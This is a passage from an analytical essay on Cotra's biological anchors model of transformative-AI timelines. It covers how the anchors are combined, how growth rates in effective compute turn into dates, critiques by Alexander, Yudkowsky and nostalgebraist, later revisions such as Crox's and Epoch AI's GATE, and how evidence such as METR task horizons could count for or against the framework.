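The choice of rule makes a large difference. The next table compares four rules applied to the same six bell curves, each centred on one of Cotra's medians with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. The calculation treats the curves as independent, leaves out the market adjustment, and keeps the tails below 10^24 and above 10^41. Only the mixture uses Cotra's weights.

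| Rule | When it is right | Median (FLOP) | Chance below 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Every anchor's method would work, so the cheapest sets the requirement | 10^26 | 88% |
| Product | The anchors are independent measurements of one quantity | 10^34.3 | 2% |
| Weighted mixture | One anchor describes the truth, and nobody knows which | 10^34.5 | 23% |
| Maximum | The system has to pass every anchor's threshold | 10^43 | About 1 in 100,000 |

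Every row starts from the same curves, but the medians differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, the whole distance from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. The mixture and the product have nearly the same median, but the chance of a requirement below 10^30 is more than ten times higher under the mixture. Choosing the product for its tidier answer would therefore badly mislead a reader who cares about early arrival.

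Cotra's weights already account for developers preferring the cheapest method that works, because they concern the minimum compute that would work. Shah read them as the chance that each path is the cheapest way to a transformative model. Taking the minimum across the anchors would count this preference twice. It would also assume that every method works, when most of Cotra's uncertainty is about which ones do.

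On Shah's reading, Cotra's forecast also implies how likely each anchor is to work if every anchor requiring less compute has failed, which she didn't state. This probability is 20/95, or about 21%, for the short-horizon network, 15/35, or about 43%, for the long-horizon network, and 10/20, or 50%, for evolution. Someone who thinks 50% is too low for a run with as much computation as all of evolution should move some of the last 10% into the anchors' range. That person would then be more confident than Cotra about the ceiling, which provides most of the information in her forecast.

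The mixture is the right rule for the question she asked, and its width reflects what she believed. Roodman's criticism still applies at an earlier stage. Using a mixture gives forecasters no incentive to work out why two frameworks disagree, and they can keep adding frameworks indefinitely without doing so. He suggested combining several frameworks into a single model with two levels of training. The inner level is the learning of one network, or of one animal as it grows up. The outer level is the search over designs, by researchers or by evolution. Each step of the outer search requires a full run of inner training.

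In those terms, the 10^41 FLOP of evolution equals about 10^17 human lifetimes of brain activity. The lifetime anchor assumes that a single inner run is enough, while the evolution anchor assumes about 10^17 of them. The disagreement is then about how many designs researchers would have to try and how little compute they could use to test each one. Both are hard to estimate, but researchers have some evidence from their own experiments. If they could narrow these estimates, they would have a reason to narrow the range, which mixing the anchors doesn't provide.

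### Keeping only the middle anchor

If the mixture's width comes mostly from uncertainty within each anchor, dropping five of the anchors should change the forecast little. Alexander reports something close to this in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the most plausible anchor is the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, which sits near the average because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He writes that the model's estimates "barely change" if you keep only that one.

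The rough curves are consistent with his view. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and the market adjustment, the medium-horizon network anchor alone has a median of 10^34.1 FLOP, and all six anchors together have a median of 10^33.8. Dropping the other five anchors raises the gain over the log-uniform prior from 0.13 to 0.19 bits, because a single curve is more concentrated than six combined.

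Alexander couldn't tell whether this was the method working as intended or good luck. A weighted average of several guesses is supposed to land near the best of them, but whether the errors cancel depends on the weights. Cotra gave 25% to the two anchors below the middle pair (lifetime and short horizon) and 25% to the two above it (long horizon and evolution). She had reasons for each weight, but nothing in the biology made the two sides equal. Alexander's own 2022 weights also balance, with 40% on each side. A reader who shared Kokotajlo's doubts about long horizons would have moved the median down.

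He also thinks the choice between the horizons matters less than it seems, because the computation available in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude short of the requirement, and errors in a growth rate compound over that whole gap. The single-anchor test is therefore a mixed result for the framework. Critics who attacked the genome anchor or the nematodes were attacking parts that hardly affected the central forecast, but the six anchors together added little to what a single estimate of the brain with a generous error bar would have provided.

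The test is about the centre of the distribution, but the early dates in Cotra's forecast come from the low side, where the short-horizon network has most of its weight. Removing that network and the other four lowers the chance of a requirement below 10^28 on these curves from about 10% to about 7%.

### An economic model that borrowed the range

Other forecasters have used the anchors' numbers without the model behind them. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect economic growth, takes as an input a single figure for the compute needed to train an AI that can do every task in the economy. The default is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, and users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI describes the default as a rough central estimate taken from Cotra, and bases the range on the distribution she reported.

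That range spans eight orders of magnitude instead of seventeen. A reader who believed the requirement lay within it, with every order equally likely, would gain log2(17/8), or about 1.1 bits, over the plain spread, more than three times the gain from Cotra's weights. All of this gain comes from excluding requirements below 10^33, where Cotra had put a good deal of probability. She gave a quarter of her weight to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which are both outside the range. The exclusion is partly reasonable, because automating every task is a more demanding goal than the transformative AI she was trying to date.

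The default is higher than every median calculated above for Cotra's weighted mixture, including those that count the last 10%. The dates also differ, since *GATE* measures effective compute from the start of 2025, while Cotra's requirement refers to the algorithms of 2020. The notes on this parameter don't mention adjusting for the difference, though elsewhere they cite algorithmic progress of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Five years at that rate would lower 10^36.5 to 10^34.5, which happens to be Cotra's median for the medium-horizon network.

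*GATE* also uses the lifetime anchor, but as a distant target for algorithms rather than an estimate of how much compute training will need. When Epoch AI considers how much further software could improve, one of its reference points is the gap between the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime and the 10^36 FLOP that Tom Davidson had taken as his median for training AGI. This gap suggests that training could become twelve orders of magnitude more efficient if machines learned as efficiently as people.

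The compute requirement chosen for full automation also affects when automation starts to spread through the economy. *GATE* sets the compute needed to automate the first fifth of tasks by moving a fixed fraction of the way, in orders of magnitude, from the full requirement back to the largest training run of early 2025, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With the default fraction of 0.55, a full requirement of 10^33 FLOP puts that milestone at about 10^29 FLOP, and a requirement of 10^41 puts it at about 10^32.6. The eight orders of magnitude of uncertainty that Epoch AI took from Cotra therefore become 3.6 orders for the compute needed to reach this milestone.

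## How a spread in compute becomes a spread in dates

The length of an order of magnitude in years depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by the same factor every year, then

years = orders of magnitude / log10(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows 3.6 times a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude annually and takes about 31 years to cover the seventeen orders between the lifetime and evolution anchors. If it grows 10.7 times a year, it gains 1.03 orders annually and covers the same range in about 17 years. In his 2026 retrospective, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives 3.6 as the rate Cotra and Davidson expected and 10.7 as the rate researchers have since measured.

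The next table applies both rates to the rounded anchors, starting from the 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 took in 2020.

| Anchor | Rounded value (FLOP) | Affordable at 3.6 times a year | Affordable at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 2022 | 2021 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 2033 | 2027 |
| Genome, and neural network with medium horizon | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
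| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 2043 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the measured growth rate, every anchor falls between 2021 and 2037, so the claim that the range fits almost any date is wrong. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2070 can't get that date from any anchor without assuming that growth slows. At the rate Cotra and Davidson expected, the anchors span thirty years, and the critics' claim is more plausible.

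Little of this precision comes from the anchors, because the log-uniform prior is just as precise. If compute grows at a constant rate, an even spread over orders of magnitude becomes an even spread over years. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the prior gives each year from 2021 to 2037 a probability of about 6%, with a median in 2029. Cotra's weights on the rounded anchors raise the median compute by half an order of magnitude, which delays the median date by about six months. Even her own, higher medians for the anchors would delay it by only a little over two years.

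### Growth that slows down and growth that speeds up

Cotra assumed that growth rates change over time. In a simplified version of her model, her rates for spending, chip prices and algorithms together add 0.38 orders of magnitude a year after 2025, so each order of magnitude takes 2.6 years.

That pace ends when spending reaches her ceiling of 1% of GDP. For an economy the size of the United States, about $21 trillion in 2020 and growing at 3% a year, the largest training run would reach the ceiling in about 2042. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, and effective compute grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, or one every four years. At that rate, all seventeen would take almost seventy years.

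The slowdown therefore pushes the later dates in the range further out and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. In his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander ran Cotra's spreadsheet with a lower spending ceiling and some other changes. He found that the long-horizon and evolution anchors probably implied no transformative AI this century, though the long-horizon anchor still implied about a 40% chance by 2100. On Karnofsky's reading of Cotra's own projections, developers could not afford as much computation as evolution used until about 2100, half a century later than in the constant-growth column above.

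Growth could also speed up. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates that an AI able to do every task in the economy would need about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than one able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew 3.6 times a year, closing that gap would take about seven years. In his model, investment rises and AI systems take over part of the research that improves them, so the median time is three years, which corresponds to growth of more than twenty times a year. If he is right, anchors above the level where AI starts doing much of this research would be reached close together in time, even if they are far apart in FLOP.

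### Why four of the six anchors landed near 2050

Alexander noticed in 2022 that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. This made him nervous because most of the inputs were, in his words, "kind of made up", with errors of several orders of magnitude. Other people had arrived at similar dates. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, though its users could have read Cotra's report. A survey of 352 AI experts, which came before the report, had a median of 2062 for AI that could outperform people at every task.

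He wrote that an optimist would compare this to the 371 known proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, which all reach the same result because it is true. A pessimist would say that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date sounds respectable, which is also the suspicion behind Platt's law.

The conversion from compute to years may explain why most of Cotra's anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050. In the simplified version of her model, effective compute rises from about 10^29 FLOP in 2030 to nearly 10^41 FLOP in 2070, so an anchor almost anywhere in the upper two-thirds of the range gets a date in that period. About 68% of anchors picked at random from the log-uniform prior would do so, compared with four of Cotra's six (67%).

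So the agreement is about what chance would produce. The full model grows more slowly than the simplified one towards the end of the century, which would narrow the range of values that count as agreement and make four out of six a little less likely by chance. The agreement would still be weak evidence that the anchors are any good. It isn't evidence of tuning either, since arbitrary numbers would have given much the same agreement at these growth rates.

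### Alexander's reweighting

In 2022 Alexander changed nine of Cotra's inputs at once, which moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

| Input | Cotra | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the lifetime anchor | 5% | 20% |
| Weight on the short-horizon network | 20% | 20% |
| Weight on the genome anchor | 10% | 0% |
| Weight on the medium-horizon network | 30% | 20% |
| Weight on the long-horizon network | 15% | 20% |
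| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 20% |
| Most that anyone will spend on a run | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP |
| Yearly growth of GDP | 3% | 2% |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Time for algorithms to double in efficiency | 2 to 3 years | 1.5 years |

Alexander's verdict was that all these changes "don't really do much".

Lowering the ceiling tenfold cuts the largest affordable run by one order of magnitude, which delays the date by only a few years. Slower chips subtract 0.03 orders of magnitude a year, while the faster algorithms add about 0.09. A test that changes all the inputs together can't show which one matters most, because large effects can cancel each other.

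The median is also less stable than the test suggests. Alexander put 40% of the weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which on his settings have less than an even chance of producing transformative AI before 2100. Most of the 50% probability needed to reach the median therefore had to come from the other three anchors, which have 60% of the weight, so the median already fell well towards the late end of their range. Moving another 20% of the weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors would probably have made the median decades later.

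An error in the compute requirement adds a fixed delay, but an error in the growth rate applies to every order of magnitude that developers still have to cover. Alexander puts the requirement twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, at 10^35 FLOP. That much compute becomes affordable in 2047 in the simplified version of Cotra's model, and in 2032 with constant growth of 10.7 times a year. To get from 2047 to 2032 by changing only the requirement, Cotra would have had to lower it by more than five orders of magnitude, to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

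### The charge that it's all Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the forecast from Cotra's model depends almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, will continue. If it continues for long enough, developers will have enough computation for anything, including a simulation of 500 million years of animal evolution. On this view, the anchors add almost nothing to the forecast.

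In the 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that he never entirely understood this objection. Cotra's forecast does assume that computation will keep getting cheaper, but it also assumes that no meteor will hit the Earth, and nobody would say that it merely restates the second assumption. The model still calculates a date from its assumptions.

The comparison with a meteor is too generous to Cotra, because a meteor is unlikely, whereas many people expected Moore's law to slow down, and she had chosen a rate of price decline faster than that of the years just before her report. If the price of computation had stopped falling in 2020 and everything else in the simplified model stayed the same, a requirement of 10^35 FLOP would become affordable in about 2073 instead of 2047, and the evolution anchor not until about 2120. So nostalgebraist was largely right about the high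 anchors, which become affordable this century in the model only if chips keep improving. The middle anchors would still become affordable, but decades later.

His criticism matters much less once the other inputs are corrected. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year. If that rate continues, 10^35 becomes affordable in 2033, and freezing the price of computation at its 2020 level delays this by only two or three years. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that developers seem on track to build very capable AI before Moore's law ends, so whether it eventually ends hasn't mattered much.

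Nostalgebraist also complained, almost in passing, about Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. By her own account, she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model, and he objected that "she spent time on the wrong things." Alexander considers this a better criticism than Nostalgebraist's main argument, which focused on a different number, because a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that its author barely examined.

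### One study of image recognition

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress draws on an image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six open-source models until each matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. They found that the compute needed to match it halved every sixteen months. They also showed a similar trend for commercial software that solves standard optimisation problems, where the time taken on fixed hardware halved about every thirteen months over 21 years.

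The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, from 2013, which mostly covered tasks outside machine learning. She didn't examine it closely, but Christiano knew the results and thought they implied a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened these halving times for two reasons. First, the studies measured narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly, whereas the cost of training a transformative model can fall only as a side effect of other progress until such a model exists. Second, a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement, so an advance in one alone wouldn't halve the total cost. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

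Readers who adjusted the other way would have been right. The next table uses the simplified model and varies only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Year that 10^35 FLOP becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3 times | 2047 |
| Hernandez and Brown, with no adjustment | 1.7 times | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate for leading models | 3.0 times | 2033 |

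Her caution about the study made the forecast seven years later, and the study itself added another seven. The table also supports Alexander's claim that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current ones.

Alexander attributes the study's low figure to the easiness of its task. Matching a 2012 network was easy by 2019, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude depending on whether the task is easy or hard.

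Mark Xu had suggested a mechanism that would produce this pattern, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that Alexander quotes in the 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. In his account, every algorithm improves with more computation over some range, beyond which the returns fall off steeply. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well with small amounts of computation, and the new ones are better mainly because they keep improving with much larger amounts. If so, a study that measures old and new methods at a level the old ones could already reach will miss most of the gain.

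Yudkowsky objected more harshly that no single rate could describe algorithmic progress. He calculated that Cotra's rate implied a gain of about fifty times since 2006, so researchers should be able to match any achievement of 2021 using 2006 methods and fifty times as much computation. He thought this plainly false. The measured rate does a little better on his test, because a threefold improvement each year compounds to about fourteen million times over fifteen years. But the test still shows a limit to the idea of effective compute. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether 1960s-style chatbots could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Presumably they couldn't, so no multiple of computation expresses the difference.

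Converting compute to years requires only a rate that holds for the next decade or so for the kind of system developers are building now. The idea of such a rate has worked fairly well for that purpose since 2020.

### What Crox changed

For his 2025 review of Davidson's version of the model, Crox used growth rates from Epoch AI and projections of what AI companies planned to spend next. The 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0 times, which gives the combined rate of 10.7. Cotra and Davidson had expected a combined rate of 3.6, which matches the growth in computation alone only by coincidence. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, which both of them had left out.

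Alexander's 2026 article still relies on these rates for 2020 to 2025. Separate data from Epoch AI agree with the rate for training compute, which is the easiest to measure. The first model in Epoch's dataset to exceed 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It used about three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, released a little under five years earlier, which is growth of roughly fourfold a year. The rate for algorithms is much less certain, as the dispute over image recognition shows.

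Crox's date of 2030 reflects changes to both the growth rates and the compute requirement. The interactive version of the model he started from predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. The new growth rates alone brought this forward to late 2034, the new requirement alone to 2032, and both together to late 2028. Crox then assumed that growth would slow after 2025, since continuing the trend past 2030 would mean spending hundreds of billions of dollars on each company's data centres. He considered several scenarios, whose dates ran from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

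In Davidson's model, then, the requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rates. Crox's change to the requirement brought it close to Cotra's middle anchors. Davidson had set it at 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022, two or more orders of magnitude above those anchors. Crox lowered it to 2 × 10^32, which is equivalent to between about 3 × 10^32 and 2 × 10^33 with the algorithms of 2020, depending on how fast algorithms improved in those two years. Cotra's genome and medium-horizon anchors both round to 10^33. If Crox's numbers are correct, Cotra's anchors were about right and her growth rates were wrong.

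Crox's estimate has some value as a check because he reached it by a different method. He judged that the leading systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, and Crox extended that curve from 2.5% to get the requirement. But the method still depends partly on biology, because Davidson based the six orders in part on how animal behaviour changes with brain size. The 2.5% is also a guess, and Crox admitted it was hard to ground in data. In his most conservative scenario, where the systems of 2024 automate only 1% and the gap is eight orders wide, the requirement is 10^35 effective FLOP.

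Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates of compute-based models are now in the 2030s, while the median in the latest large survey of AI researchers is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

### Rates entered as single numbers

Hobbhahn had called the forecast overconfident because Cotra entered each growth rate as a single value, although the rates were uncertain and could change over time. Anyone could change the rates in her spreadsheet and see the date move, but the published probabilities for each year included none of that uncertainty. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

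The chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2031 could depend heavily on how fast effective compute grows. We can estimate it by spreading Cotra's weights on the rounded anchors within the five cells used to measure their information gain, and keeping her 10% for requirements above every anchor. If effective compute is certain to grow 3.6-fold a year, the chance is about 14%, not far from the 10% she published. If it is certain to grow 10.7-fold a year, the chance is about 63%. A forecaster in 2020 who thought the slower rate three times as likely as the faster one should have said 26%, nearly twice the chance at the slower rate alone.

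Anyone in 2020 could have seen this without knowing the true rate, by treating the published range of halving times, and the possibility that one image-recognition study was unrepresentative, as part of the uncertainty. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input over its plausible range, would have identified algorithmic progress as the term to worry about. Sarma and colleagues ask for such analyses of the models that now shape expectations about AI, and for systematic comparison of the models' predictions with what happens.

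How much the anchors will matter also depends on future growth in effective compute. Suppose it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2030, then by about 1.8 a year, the pace Cotra expected after spending hits its ceiling. A requirement of 10^33 FLOP still becomes affordable by 2030. But a requirement of 10^36 becomes affordable in 2041, rather than in 2033 as it would with continued fast growth, and one of 10^41 in 2061 rather than 2037. An error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement therefore shifts the date by about three years if fast growth continues, but by more than a decade if growth slows first.

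## What evidence could count against the framework

If transformative AI arrives long before or after 2052, that alone won't show which part of Cotra's forecast was wrong. The forecast depends on growth rates for spending, chip prices and algorithms, on a distribution for the compute requirement, and on the premise that bigger training runs will keep producing more capable systems. Evidence can count against any one of these without counting against the others.

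The growth rates can be tested every year, and people who reject the anchors can forecast them too. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put questions to superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, and its organisers inferred inputs to Cotra's model from the answers. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the superforecasters differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency, and their inputs substantially changed the model's output. On Epoch AI's estimates, some of their forecasts were already wrong by 2023, even though they made them later than Cotra and for nearer dates.

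The tournament produced no forecasts of the compute requirement. A question about the requirement can't be resolved until transformative AI exists, whereas a question about spending in 2024 can be resolved by 2025.

### Scoring one event

One event can refute a probability forecast only if the forecaster gave that event no chance at all. Cotra did this for requirements below 10^23 FLOP, and the plain spread does it for everything outside 10^24 to 10^41. Any other outcome only earns the forecaster a score, and the usual one is logarithmic:

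score = log2(probability the forecaster gave to what happened)

A perfect score is zero. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a 50% chance scores −1 bit, and one that gave it a 10% chance scores −3.3 bits. Statisticians like this rule because forecasters maximize their expected score by stating what they believe.

The next table scores both forecasts according to the order of magnitude in which the requirement falls. It uses the rounded anchors and five cells from the information-gain calculation, and spreads each cell's probability evenly across the cell. The last column shows how confident a reader who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would be in Cotra's weights after learning where the requirement falls.

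| Requirement turns out near (FLOP) | Plain spread (bits) | Cotra's weights (bits) | Confidence in Cotra's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | −4.09 | −5.75 | 24% |
| 10^30 | −4.09 | −4.34 | 46% |
| 10^33 | −4.09 | −2.75 | 72% |
| 10^36 | −4.09 | −4.58 | 41% |
| 10^40 | −4.09 | −4.49 | 43% |

Even if the requirement turned out to be near 10^33, the best result for the anchors, there would still be a 28% chance that the plain spread was the better forecast. If Cotra's weights are correct, they gain an average of 0.32 bits per event over the plain spread. Building odds of 20 to 1 in their favour would therefore take about fourteen independent events of this kind, and transformative AI will arrive at most once.

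A score based on dates mostly measures the assumed growth rates. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030. Cotra's published forecast gave about a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, which scores −3.3 bits. The same weights, converted to years at the measured growth rate, give about 63%, which scores −0.7. The difference in growth rates accounts for about 2.7 bits of the penalty, more than the gap between the two forecasts in any row of the table. An arrival in 2030 would be strong evidence against Cotra's growth rates but weak evidence about her anchors.

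### What non-arrival has ruled out so far

The absence of transformative AI is also evidence. Cotra defined a transformative model as one that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and nothing like that had happened by late 2026. Each time a larger training run leaves the economy roughly as it was, the forecaster cuts off the bottom of both distributions and rescales the rest to 100%.

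Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is 2.7 orders of magnitude above the bottom of the range, so the training run rules out 16% of the plain spread and about 5% of the probability under Cotra's weights.

But those figures leave out algorithmic progress since 2020, and the compute requirement is stated for 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's compute is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Fifteen more months at the measured growth rate of 10.7 times a year would bring that to about 2 × 10^30 by October 2026. Applying the same rate from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to that date gives about 3 × 10^29. Both estimates are extrapolations, and they fall on either side of 10^30.

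| Compute passed without arrival (FLOP) | Plain spread ruled out | Cotra's weights ruled out | Next three orders, plain spread | Next three orders, Cotra's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 15% |
| 10^30 | 35% | 20% | 27% | 37% |
| 10^33 | 53% | 50% | 38% | 57% |
| 10^36 | 71% | 78% | 60% | 59% |

The last two columns give the chance that the requirement lies within the next three orders of magnitude, given that it hasn't been met yet. At the measured growth rate, developers cover three orders in just under three years. Starting from 10^30, the plain spread implies a 27% chance that developers will have enough compute to train transformative AI by about autumn 2029, and Cotra's weights imply a 37% chance.

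Those numbers leave out the 10% that Cotra reserved for requirements above every anchor. If both forecasts reserve it, the chances fall to 23% for the plain spread and 33% for the anchors. The gap depends on how tightly the probability clusters around 10^33. If the cells are replaced with bell curves that have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude and are centred on Cotra's own medians, her weights also give 23%, so the anchors add nothing to the forecast for the next three years.

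The continued absence of transformative AI also changes the weights on the anchors. In 2020, when Cotra cut off the part of the lifetime curve that existing systems had ruled out, she also reduced that anchor's weight to reflect the lost probability. Six years later, applying the same step to the bell curves at 10^30 FLOP changes her weights surprisingly little. The lifetime anchor falls from 5% to about 1.5% and the short-horizon network from 20% to 15%, while the medium-horizon network rises from 30% to 33% and the chance that every anchor is too low rises from 10% to 12%.

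All of this assumes that a level of compute is ruled out as soon as somebody reaches it without success. Cotra's definition gives researchers two to five years to design the training run, so this year's compute might still be enough for a system that nobody has built with it yet. Allowing three years for the design lowers the top of the excluded range to about 10^27 FLOP, and the shares ruled out drop to 18% and 6%.

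Her market argument goes the other way. She had discounted requirements up to four orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's compute. Applying the same rule from 10^30 would rule out 47% of the plain spread and 38% of the probability in her weights, and would cut the chances for the next three orders to 13% and 22% respectively. The argument is weaker now because companies could easily have spent a thousand times more than AlphaStar's $1 million, but by 2023 some runs cost more than $100 million. A company might well believe that a run a thousand times larger would work and be unable to afford it.

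### The bet that scaling would keep working

The premise that larger training runs keep producing better systems has been tested more severely than the estimate of how much computation is required. In July 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release, Cotra listed ways that even a very large run might fail. One was that the standard training method would get stuck in poor solutions however much computation it used, though she saw no strong reason to expect this. If it had happened, larger systems would have stopped improving, and developers would have found out within a few years.

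Yudkowsky expected the exact GPT design to stall a little beyond GPT-3. In 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote that he suspected a brain-sized version would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". This was a bold guess, and more specific than anything Cotra had said on the subject.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times longer.

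Yudkowsky can still say that his guess was never tested, because developers have not trained a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters with 2021 methods, and today's systems rely on additional kinds of training and much more computation when answering. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky had bet on a design "not too far off" the GPT one, but neither he nor Yudkowsky specified how different a design could be and still count. But Yudkowsky offered his guess to show that nobody could know that more compute would bring more ability, and the record since 2021 is against him on that broader point.

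In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats the record as a success for Cotra. Models began to use much more computation while answering in 2024. He considers this break too small to matter on a scale of orders of magnitude, and notes that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring. He may be right, but he decided what size of break would matter after seeing it. Yudkowsky had warned that somebody in 2040 would look back and claim that everything since 2020 had happened on trend, and that nobody could say in advance which trend that person would choose.

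The success of scaling is only weak evidence for the anchors themselves. Scaling could continue for ten more orders of magnitude whether the requirement is 10^28 or 10^40 FLOP. Someone who spread probability evenly over the same range in 2020 was also betting that scaling would work.

### Horizon length and METR's task lengths

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of horizon length back to Cotra's report, where it is part of the compute requirement. Her horizon is the amount of experience a model must process during training before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. METR measures what the finished system can do, so its results don't measure this part of the requirement.

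The length of a task and the horizon needed to learn it can differ widely. In Cotra's example, a typical game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program learned to play it well with a horizon of only about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy over the whole game didn't matter. Cotra also expected that a model trained on sums with more and more digits would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic and handle sums far longer than any it had seen.

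Suppose the two quantities were the same anyway. Sixteen hours is about 58,000 seconds, a little above the middle of Cotra's medium band. With the constants she used for the video-game learner, her formula gives about 4 × 10^35 FLOP to train a brain-sized network at that horizon, more than five orders of magnitude above the effective compute of 2026. Systems that handle 16-hour tasks already exist, but the formula doesn't require them to be as large as a brain. With 10^30 FLOP and the same horizon, it allows a network of about 2.5 × 10^11 parameters, roughly a thousandth of the brain-sized one. The measurement therefore can't refute the formula unless somebody also fixes the network size.

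Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that the hypothesis can't be used in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Horizon length is hard to measure accurately, and techniques such as curriculum learning, in which a model starts with easier examples, reduce the compute by an amount that is hard to work out. The paper calls the evidence for its conclusion weak. If the conclusion holds, the three neural-network anchors, to which Cotra gives 65% of the weight, differ only in a quantity that nobody can observe.

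The short-horizon anchor is the claim that a brain-sized network trained with feedback every few seconds would be transformative. Nobody has trained such a network, so METR's results don't rule the anchor out. Alexander concludes on Astral Codex Ten that they do, because AI systems have passed a horizon of seconds without being transformative. A system that learned to do a day's work mainly from short exercises would be evidence for the anchor. The compute already used does count against it, but on the rounded figures about a third of its probability still lies above 10^30 FLOP.

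Cotra's more modest prediction, about models trained on short horizons, did well. She thought models trained this way could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people do, or make it much more efficient. In her customer service example, developers would train a model on internet text, adjust it to imitate call transcripts, and then improve it with people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI built ChatGPT in much the same way two years later. This supports her understanding of machine learning, but the prediction didn't depend on the biology.

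### Ways to avoid a bad result

A defender of the framework could protect it from the evidence in several ways, starting with the definition of transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same definition can move the dates people give by ten to fifteen years. In the survey of AI researchers, the forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who never says which of these events counts as transformative AI can claim that it arrived early or deny it.

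Cotra's forecast puts 10% of its probability above all the anchors, but evidence could still count against it. If effective compute passes 10^41 FLOP without a transformative system, her forecast scores −3.3 bits, while one that put 50% above the anchors scores −1. That would be fairly strong evidence against hers, favoring the other forecast by 5 to 1. At the measured growth rate, effective compute couldn't pass 10^41 FLOP before about 2037.

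Cotra let each anchor's weight cover any method that needs about as much compute as the anchor estimates. So if a small network trained for an enormously long time became transformative at 10^33 FLOP, the result would count in favor of both the genome anchor and the medium-horizon network anchor. This makes sense if the anchors are only meant to produce a distribution over FLOP, but the result would not be evidence about whether brains were the right comparison.

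The choice of horizon gives the forecaster the most freedom. Cotra considered a rule in which a fraction q of the training goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 shortens the overall effective horizon from about 4.4 years to 15 minutes. Nobody has measured q, and the choice of its value can change the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude, nearly a third of the whole range.

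Yudkowsky's position is also hard to prove wrong. If AGI arrives around 2040, he expects it to come by a route forecasters don't know about, so Cotra's parameters will have been irrelevant. If it arrives around 2025 by a route researchers do know about, he says her model was also wrong. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning was roughly right about early dates, but only a late arrival by present methods would have counted against it.

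### When a revision is learning

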